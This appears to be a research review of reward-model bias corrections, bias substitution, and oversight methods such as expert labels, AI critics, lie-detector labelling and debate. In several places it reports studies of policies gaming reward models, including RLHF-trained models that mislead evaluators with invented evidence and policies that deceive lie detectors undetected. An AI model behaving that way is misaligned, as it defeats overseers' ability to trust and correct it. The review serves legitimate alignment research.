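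If hedging had been equally common in long and short answers, the share of confident answers would have been 67% with or without the length bonus. The shift from one feature to another depends on how the features are correlated in the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues describe optimisation pressure as being redirected between features, which suggests that the total pressure is fixed, but their mathematics includes no fixed total.

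Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than replies that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore favour endorsement. The link may depend on how one measures sycophancy, though, because the models' separate one-word verdicts on the same posts had no clear relation to length.

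An earlier image-recognition paper, *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), found that training a network to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by comparing two policies optimised from the same model with the same β. One maximises the original reward and the other maximises the corrected reward. Each policy's responses form its policy-induced distribution, and they can differ greatly from the fixed responses in the audit distribution.

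The outcome depends on whether the two policies differ in true reward, and whether they differ in the average level of any spurious feature other than the one the correction targeted.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution, neutral |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution, harmful |

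For example, a length correction that makes answers shorter and more accurate but also more flattering is a contaminated success. A developer who checks only length and accuracy would miss the increase in flattery.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too large or because the feature carried real information, as length did when the extra 30 words warned of a drug interaction. Applying only part of the correction can distinguish the two causes. If some fraction gives a higher true reward than no correction, the full correction was too large. If no fraction does, the correction is removing useful information.

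A change in either direction counts as substitution under the definition. If a length penalty made answers shorter, less flattering and less accurate, the result would be classified in the table as harmful substitution, even though length and flattery, the two unwanted features, had both decreased. A report of substitution should therefore state which feature changed and whether it rose or fell.

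The definition also misses any shift towards an excessive amount of a partly informative feature, because such a feature does not count as spurious.

### Why scores on fixed responses cannot separate the outcomes

Suppose a developer corrects a reward model and uses the corrected reward to train four different policies. Every score the developer can compute on a given audit set, including accuracy and the correlation with length, depends only on the reward model, the correction and the audit set. The scores are therefore the same for all four policies, even if the outcomes differ.

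Lamparth and colleagues prove that removing one bias can strengthen another, using an example in which the reward model gives equal weight to three features, labelled here as length, confidence and correctness. Only correctness matters. The correction removes the weight on length, which lowers average length by one unit in every case. The other two features move according to how they correlate with length in the starting policy's answers. The table follows their construction at β = 1, except that it reverses the correlation between length and confidence so that confidence rises.

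| Length and confidence | Length and correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The missing information is about the policy's own answers, which the audit set doesn't contain. Measuring more features of the audit responses therefore doesn't help, and neither does knowing the true reward of each one.

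The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. Scores on fixed responses can still help predict how well a reward model performs when used for selection or training. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with performance under reinforcement learning.

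The proof also relies on an audit set that differs from the starting policy's answers. If it consists of those answers, a developer who knows β can reweight them to estimate what the optimised policy would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours answers that were rare at the start, because the sample will contain few of them.

Corrections usually also change the spread of the scores, so they can strengthen or weaken optimisation without changing a model's ranking accuracy. For example, halving every score leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after a correction.

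A second theorem shows that measuring the true reward and the average of each spurious feature on the responses of both optimised policies would be enough. This is true almost by definition, since those quantities define the outcomes. The practical difficulty is measuring the true reward. At $60 per verdict, 200 comparisons between the two policies' answers would cost $12,000 and give an estimate of the win rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

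Measuring length and stated confidence takes very little effort in comparison. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least those two features and sycophancy, and testing each correction on two or more unrelated starting policies. Even then, these checks would cover only the features someone had thought to measure.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in an actual training run. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and trained it against Skywork-Llama-8B on general instructions. The reward was:

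reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each. They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. For each TriviaQA question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was correct.

| Measure | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
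| Average response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the larger penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers, stated higher confidence and was wrong more often on TriviaQA. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as a spurious feature, so the change is a harmful substitution.

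Most of the increase in overconfidence comes from the fall in accuracy. Average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. The drop in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and the rise in confidence accounts for only 0.04.

The size of the effect is uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4, confidence and accuracy changed in the same directions as at λ = 8, but the changes were too small to be conclusive with four runs.

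### What the control rules out

The control runs, at λ = 0, used the same reward model, prompts and training algorithm without the penalty. Accuracy and confidence both stayed close to those of the original model. Reinforcement learning against this reward model was therefore not enough to cause the decline without the penalty.

The control does not show how the length penalty caused these results. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, and a policy that can no longer gain reward from length gains it from confidence instead. But the penalty could produce the same results even if confidence earned no reward. To shorten its answers, the policy may drop hedges, as well as working that would have helped it reach the right answer.

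The loss of written working is a less convincing explanation for TriviaQA than for mathematics, since recalling a fact takes few steps, but the experiment does not rule it out. The researchers measured response length on 50 general prompts, not on the TriviaQA answers. They also did not check whether the penalised policies refused to answer more often, and a refusal would count as a wrong answer. The stable MMLU score does not rule out lost working either, because choosing a letter requires very little writing.

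Two further experiments could help show whether the reward model's preference for confidence explains the rise in confidence. One is to train with the same length penalty but a reward model that does not favour confidence. If confidence still rose, the preference would not be needed to explain it. The other is to compare penalised answers to the same question and test whether the reward model scores the more confident ones higher at equal length. Lamparth and colleagues suggest this second test but say they have not run it.

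Another limitation is that the researchers fixed the penalties in advance instead of estimating how strongly the reward model favoured length. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by 8 points, which may be far more than the length bonus the penalty was meant to cancel. If so, the experiment would show the effects of an excessive penalty, and a smaller one might do no harm. The experiment also covers only one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

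Other work supports parts of the explanation. Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found ten features that the same reward model rewarded but a strong AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations. A policy could therefore exploit other biases, although that study did not measure confidence. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Miao and others trained three larger models with a fixed length penalty and saw overcautious refusals late in training. They described the refusals but did not measure how often an unpenalised policy refused.

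The length penalty did not increase every bias. Without the penalty, the model abandoned 58% of its correct answers after a user questioned them. At λ = 8, it abandoned 60%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Testing published length corrections again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing corrections under best-of-n selection, taking the answer that each reward model scored highest out of 64 for each prompt. The first correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction. The second, a calibration by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), subtracts the typical reward at each length, like the correction that Shinoda and colleagues applied to FsfairX.

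Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But within each prompt, where selection takes place, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-adjusted win rate of the answers selected after calibration against those the uncorrected model selected.

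| Reward model | Correlation before | After removing a direction | After calibration | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

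In the earlier example with one easy and one hard question, calibrating for length strengthens an existing preference for short answers. In the pooled data, scores rose by about 0.007 points per word, although the shorter answer to each question scored higher. Subtracting this apparent bonus makes the pooled correlation zero, but it also widens the shorter answer's lead from 0.2 points to 0.34 on the easy question and 0.49 on the hard one.

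The calibration made selections slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two, with no clear change for the fifth. On grade-school mathematics, it lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's selections from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing a direction worked better on the general prompts, improving selections for four of the five models, but it also made AllenAI-Llama-8B's selections worse.

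The comparison favours the direction method in two ways. Its direction came from long and short answers to the same prompt, while the calibration used a trend across prompts. The researchers also ran the calibration at its default strength instead of adjusting it for each model. The papers by Lamparth and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues share three authors, so an independent replication would be useful.

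These results show a gap between audit scores and selection, but they do not show that removing one bias strengthened another. The researchers did not measure confidence, flattery or any other untargeted feature of the selected answers, so the harmful cases could equally be overcorrections.

### A survey of thirty corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of them the only evidence is from the new tests above. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen, including patterning, did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

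In one of the five failures, Singhal and colleagues tried to balance the lengths of winning and losing answers in the training data. On general questions, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. This suggests that most of the model's earlier advantage over guessing came from length.

The survey shows how little researchers have looked for side effects. None of the 30 works measured how a correction changed a policy's expressed confidence. But the survey does not show that the other 25 corrections failed. Many of the works report real improvements, and most appeared before Lamparth and colleagues introduced the standard that the survey applies.

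### From edited rewards to richer labels

The theory of bias substitution is about edits that reduce a reward's reliance on one feature. Replacing quick votes with expert verdicts instead produces a new reward model in which every weight may differ. Extending the theory to that change is therefore an inference, which Lamparth and colleagues do not test.

Training on expert verdicts may have a similar effect. Suppose experts ignore flattery but still tend to choose longer answers because those cover more cases. A reward model trained on their verdicts would lose its bonus for flattery but keep one for length. If the policy's flattering answers had mostly been short, removing the flattery bonus would also make its answers longer, just as removing the length bonus made them more confident in the example above.

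But richer labels may also train the reward model to detect substance it previously missed, which subtracting a bias cannot do. Detecting more of the substance would reduce the model's reliance on every surface correlate at once. In the earlier worked example, the weight on length fell to exactly zero when the model could detect the substance in every pair.

To find out which effect is larger, the developer would have to train the same starting policy against each reward model, then have careful reviewers judge the new answers and measure their length, confidence and flattery. Comparing the two reward models on a fixed set of answers would not show this. The table of outcomes would still apply, because it depends only on how the two policies differ, not on how the developer changed the reward.

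## Labels from expert, careful or assisted reviewers

A reviewer with more time, expertise or help can reach a different verdict. Much less research has tested whether training a reward model on the new verdicts reduces its reliance on surface correlates. The evidence on verdicts comes from people judging summaries, code and chatbot answers. For reward models, there is one study with human judgements and two with simulated reviewers.

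### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether raters miss more factual errors when an answer sounds confident. Five language models answered requests in a cautious tone, an assertive tone or no particular tone. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers found a factual error, excluding refusals.

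| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, and they ranked the three tones in the opposite order to the researchers. Their pay rates imply that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error.

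The researchers' checks are an imperfect standard, because the researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 answers per tone. That sample is large enough to establish the 22-point gap between the two groups on assertive answers. The difference between the researchers' figures for cautious and assertive answers is less certain, because it is under two standard errors. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

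These figures allow an estimate of what a reward model that cannot check facts would learn from each set of labels. Suppose every training pair has one assertive and one cautious answer, with independent errors. If the reviewer sees an error in only one answer, they prefer the other; otherwise they choose at random. With the crowdworkers' error rates, the reviewer prefers the assertive answer in 52% of pairs, and the model learns a bonus of 0.10 for an assertive tone. With the researchers' rates, the reviewer prefers the cautious answer in 56% of pairs, and the model learns a bonus of 0.24 for caution. At β = 0.1, ideal optimisation would multiply the odds of an assertive answer over a cautious one by 2.7 in the first case, and the odds of a cautious answer over an assertive one by 11 in the second.

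In this example, careful checking reverses the bias and makes it larger. The new bias might do less harm, since the assertive answers were wrong more often, but a policy could earn the bonus by hedging correct answers.

Instructions can also change labels, even when the raters aren't experts. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings matched the errors more closely when raters had checked for errors first. But the same person gave both judgements, so a poor general impression could have lowered the rating and led the rater to report more errors. The study offers some evidence of this. Raters marked more answers as factually incorrect when the researchers deliberately paired them with the wrong questions, although being off topic does not make a statement false.

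### Help from a critic

Two OpenAI studies tested whether criticisms written by a language model help people find faults. The earlier one, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), asked people to list the faults in short summaries, with no time limit. Some reviewers also saw up to eight of the model's criticisms. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately hidden. Reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without them.

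Reviewers assisted by the critic wrote more criticisms, including more invalid ones, but were about as accurate per criticism. The summary writers judged 71% of assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. Assisted reviewers averaged 0.96 valid criticisms per summary and unassisted reviewers averaged 0.62, which implies about 0.39 and 0.23 invalid ones.

Assisted reviewers also gave lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 for model-written summaries, compared with 5.6 without assistance. If the critic lowered every rating by the same 0.7 points, a reward model trained on comparisons would learn nothing new. The critic has to expose more faults in one answer than in the other to change the label.

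*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied a more expensive kind of review, in which contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took about 50 minutes to review one piece of code. OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in an answer. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. They reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than unassisted contractors.

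The team then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

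Selection probably explains part of that difference, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have lowered some ratings.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted labels because they considered it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance". Such biases could arise because many reviewers may use the same critic. If the critic misleads all of them about an unusual but correct style of code, the reward model learns to penalise that style.

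CriticGPT could acquire such a bias from its own training, because OpenAI optimised it against a reward model that predicted contractors' ratings of critiques. OpenAI found that longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones. The researchers could adjust this balance, but did not know which setting would produce the best labels.

Both critics were much weaker than current language models, so their detection rates are out of date. Kenton and colleagues trained a newer critic in their 2026 experiment, but they gave its critiques to a live model judge rather than to people labelling data for a reward model.

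### When there is no settled preference

More time helps a reviewer only if there is something to find out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations do not record a settled preference. One annotator in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, saw the same greeting and polite reply three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100.

In the same dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% of these to annotators having no real preference. Another 32% seemed to reflect preferences formed on the spot, depending on what annotators noticed at the time. These cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the percentages do not measure how common either problem is in preference data generally.

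A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The more consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

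That result does not show that the consistent annotators were right, because someone who rates almost every request near 100 will look consistent even without reading carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

The argument applies to some expert verdicts more than others. A drug dose is correct or incorrect whatever the reviewer prefers, but a doctor may have no settled view on how blunt an answer to an anxious patient should be. A developer could measure how often experts contradict themselves by having them repeat 100 of their verdicts after a few weeks, which would cost $6,000 at $60 each. This would not reveal experts who consistently apply different standards, as the three psychiatrists in the earlier example did.

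### A policy trained on untimed judgements

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing careful labels with quick ones. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and to argue for its answer. They trained one version against a reward model fitted to 8,525 judgements from people with no time limit, and another against a reward model fitted to 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena.

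New evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. A separate programming experiment rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, a stand-in for the simple checks that reviewers tend to write, and used no learned reward model. Evaluators had ten minutes per program.

| Source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after training |
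|---|---|---|
| Untimed judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy tests (programming) | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the answers, but evaluators accepted many more of the wrong ones. On the reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points with either reward model, so the untimed judgements gave no visible protection.

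This comparison cannot isolate the effect of care. The two datasets differ in size and subject, and one contains ratings of single answers while the other contains comparisons. The untimed evaluators may also have lacked the decisive evidence. Their judgements came from an earlier study of debate, and McAleese and colleagues note that judges in such studies mostly answered questions about stories they had not read. Wen and colleagues list the question, the options and the argument as the reward model's input, but not the passage. Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who cannot check quotations against the passage, and a reward model without the passage cannot check them either.

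In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for answers that were actually correct. Its accuracy improved, and the rise in wrong answers accepted was much smaller, which supports the view that the reward was at fault. They did not measure how strongly either reward model favoured length, confidence or any other surface feature, so the study shows the effect on the policy but does not identify the correlate.

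The results also cast doubt on the usual remedy of collecting new labels on a policy's latest answers. After the policy was trained against the reward model fitted to untimed judgements, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the reading questions, which is worse than guessing between two options, so most new labels from them would have been wrong. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

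### Comparing expert labels with crowd labels

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can improve them further. This claim is about accuracy and does not address surface biases. A limited search found no study that trained reward models on expert and crowd labels for the same answers and measured each model's surface biases.

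Such an experiment could start from the 5,000 pairs in the earlier example. Experts and crowdworkers would label every pair, and the developer would train reward models from the same base model on three sets of labels:

- the crowd labels;
- the expert verdicts;
- the expert verdicts with random errors added, until they disagree with the originals as often as the crowd labels do.

The last set separates two advantages of expert labels. If the model trained on it is less biased than the crowd model, the crowd's errors must add more bias than random errors do. Comparing the same model with the one trained on clean expert verdicts shows the effect of having fewer errors. If all three models have a similar bias, the likely source is a correlation among the answers or a preference inherited from the base model. The earlier worked example gives reason to expect such a bias, because perfect labels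 still left some weight on length.

To measure the biases, the developer could rewrite answers twice, as Reber and colleagues did, and have experts judge the rewritten pairs. The developer would need to report results separately for questions the base model can answer and questions that require looking something up. Expert labels might remove a bias in the first group but not in the second, and an average would hide this.

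Comparing equal numbers of labels would not show a developer how best to spend a fixed budget. If a crowd label costs $1, the $300,000 that pays for 5,000 expert verdicts would buy 300,000 crowd labels. To test value for money fairly, a developer would also train a reward model on that larger set, then train the same policy against each reward model and have experts judge the new answers.

### Labels made with a lie detector

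A cheaper approach is to reserve expensive reviewers for answers that look suspicious. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a version of this in which a lie detector chooses the answers. They built a dataset of 65,000 prompts, each with background information, a question, one truthful answer and one answer that contradicts the background. The labels come from the following steps:

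1. Expensive reviewers mark answers as truthful or deceptive for about 5% of the examples.
2. The developer trains a simple classifier, the lie detector, to predict those marks from a language model's internal activations.
3. The detector screens the remaining answers. Expensive reviewers assess the ones it flags, and cheap reviewers assess the rest.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the resulting preferences.

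Cundy and Gleave used simulated reviewers rather than people. They assigned a value of 1 to a truthful answer, 2 to an undetected lie and −1 to a detected lie, then sampled each label using the Bradley-Terry formula. An undetected lie was therefore preferred to a truthful answer 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12% of the time.

Policies became mostly honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, or when a strong KL penalty kept them close to an honest starting model. Training with DPO, in which the policy does not explore new answers, also kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Otherwise, reinforcement learning tended to produce policies that deceived without being caught, even at a detection rate of 70%, where truthful answers would win about 70% of the training comparisons.

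Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the procedure with larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter one.

They also measured how often each reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest answer. This happened less often when the detector used for labelling caught more lies, and policies trained against those reward models deceived less. Here, changing how the labels were made did change the reward model. One reason is that a better detector leaves fewer undetected lies in the training data, so the reward model has fewer examples of cheap reviewers preferring them.

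Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the improvement with size to the larger policies being more honest before reinforcement learning began, which offset the reward models' preference for undetected lies. Larger reward models did not prefer honesty more, and at detection rates of 80% or less they favoured undetected lies more strongly than small ones did.

False alarms can make the method expensive. When the detector's training data matched the task, it flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for models above 1 billion parameters, at a 90% detection rate. With a detector trained on a different dataset, the figure exceeded 30% for Qwen models. For 5,000 truthful answers at $60 per review, needless reviews would cost $9,000 at a 3% false-alarm rate and $90,000 at 30%. In another test, the detector was trained on other models' answers and then applied to answers from the model being trained.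 At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers.

One variant avoids the cost of review by rejecting every flagged answer. It produced about as little undetected deception as the full procedure when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. But it scores wrongly flagged truthful answers as low as detected lies, so any wording that often triggers the detector could become a surface correlate. Neither study measured how useful the answers were, and a policy could avoid deception while becoming less helpful.

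The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you" and then "However". Many of these answers were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a template that earned a high reward whatever followed it. The dataset makes this plausible, because its truthful answers often disclose a problem that the deceptive ones conceal, and "Unfortunately" is a natural way to begin such a disclosure. Larger Llama models showed milder patterns, such as opening with "Certainly".

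The researchers did not test how the reward model responds to the template itself. One could add the same opening to truthful and deceptive answers and score them again. If the opening raised the scores of both, the reward model would be rewarding answers for sounding like confessions, even though the labels were based on whether the answers were true.

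## Labels from debates

The form of debate most relevant to training labels has three roles. A proposer answers the question, a critic assesses it, and a judge, usually a weaker model or a person, decides whether the answer is correct. Some debates add rebuttals. In others, researchers assign the debaters opposite answers and the judge chooses between them.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. In assigned consultancy, the model must defend the wrong answer half the time, while in open consultancy it defends the answer it considers right.

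Suppose a proposer gives a drug's dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. A consultant would argue that 50 mg is reasonable. A critic could point out that the patient would need ten standard tablets at once, which the judge can check quickly. But a critic could also write a long, forceful attack on a correct answer, and a judge who cannot check it might believe it. Debates are therefore a useful source of labels only if they make verdicts more accurate, and the labels will be biased if anything besides being right helps a debater win. The judges in these experiments are nearly all live.

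### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Over three rounds, each debater defended one of two possible answers, and a tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. The table shows how often the judge chose the correct answer.

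| Judge | No arguments | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate supplied much of the missing information but not all of it.

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive, for example by sampling several and keeping the one that a model rated highest. Training on a judge's verdicts also favors persuasive arguments, but more strongly. The judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters did, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar benefit from training the debaters.

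People spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 verdicts, an average of more than nine minutes each. They also stated how confident they were, which could help a developer choose which verdicts to use as labels. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%.

These gains might come only from debaters quoting text that the judge could not otherwise see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions, including some in mathematics and logic where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task. But where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave little or no advantage over having the judge answer alone.

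The same study let the consultant choose its answer. The judge then believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting correct ones. Both 2024 studies used models that are now far out of date, so their accuracy figures matter less than the finding that debate helped most when the judge lacked information.

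### When the judge can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to the harder case with newer models, using competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and the researchers knew whether each solution was correct. They compared debate with open consultancy and let the critic agree or disagree with the solution, so neither side had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

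They measured the verdicts with macro-F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. For correct solutions, precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. The two combine as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for incorrect solutions gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

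*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 follow-up post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for all eight combinations of task and models.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
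| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
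| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings and had no clear effect on the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the large Qwen models on code shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. Consultancy still did worse than debate on code even with a second consultant added to match the extra computing that a critic needs.

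For those three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that it rejected stayed about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong solutions the more important error, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. This somewhat understates the harm of rejecting correct answers, because many training methods compare answers to the same prompt, so a wrongly rejected answer also becomes less likely.

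Almost all of the gain came from the first critique. In the three pairings that benefited, adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. A developer who wants only one label per answer could therefore skip the rest of the debate.

On mathematics, debate helped less than a comparison with consultancy suggests. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well when it saw only the answer. Consultancy had lowered its score by persuading it to accept wrong solutions. For the large Qwen models, debate was 15.5 points better than consultancy but only 4.9 points better than the answer alone. The answer alone is the more useful baseline, because a developer choosing how to label data can already show the judge only the answer. Against that baseline, the three large gains on code and logic are still between 15 and 19 points.

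A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in more balanced proportions. Consultancy makes judges accept more often, so debate could score higher without helping them tell right from wrong. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random verdicts would score at each acceptance rate. For the large Qwen models on code, they would score 49.8 at the debate rate and 48.7 at the consultancy rate, a gap of about one point, whereas the measured gap was 14. Debate also raised ordinary accuracy, by 7.6 points for that pairing and by almost 11 for each of the two pairings on logic.

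### A better critic and a judge who checks

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

They tested the first condition by comparing the critic's verdicts with those of a judge who saw only the answer. In the two code pairings that did not benefit, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or only 0.7 points better, so it could add almost nothing. The critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them in every pairing, so that alone was not enough for a pairing to benefit.

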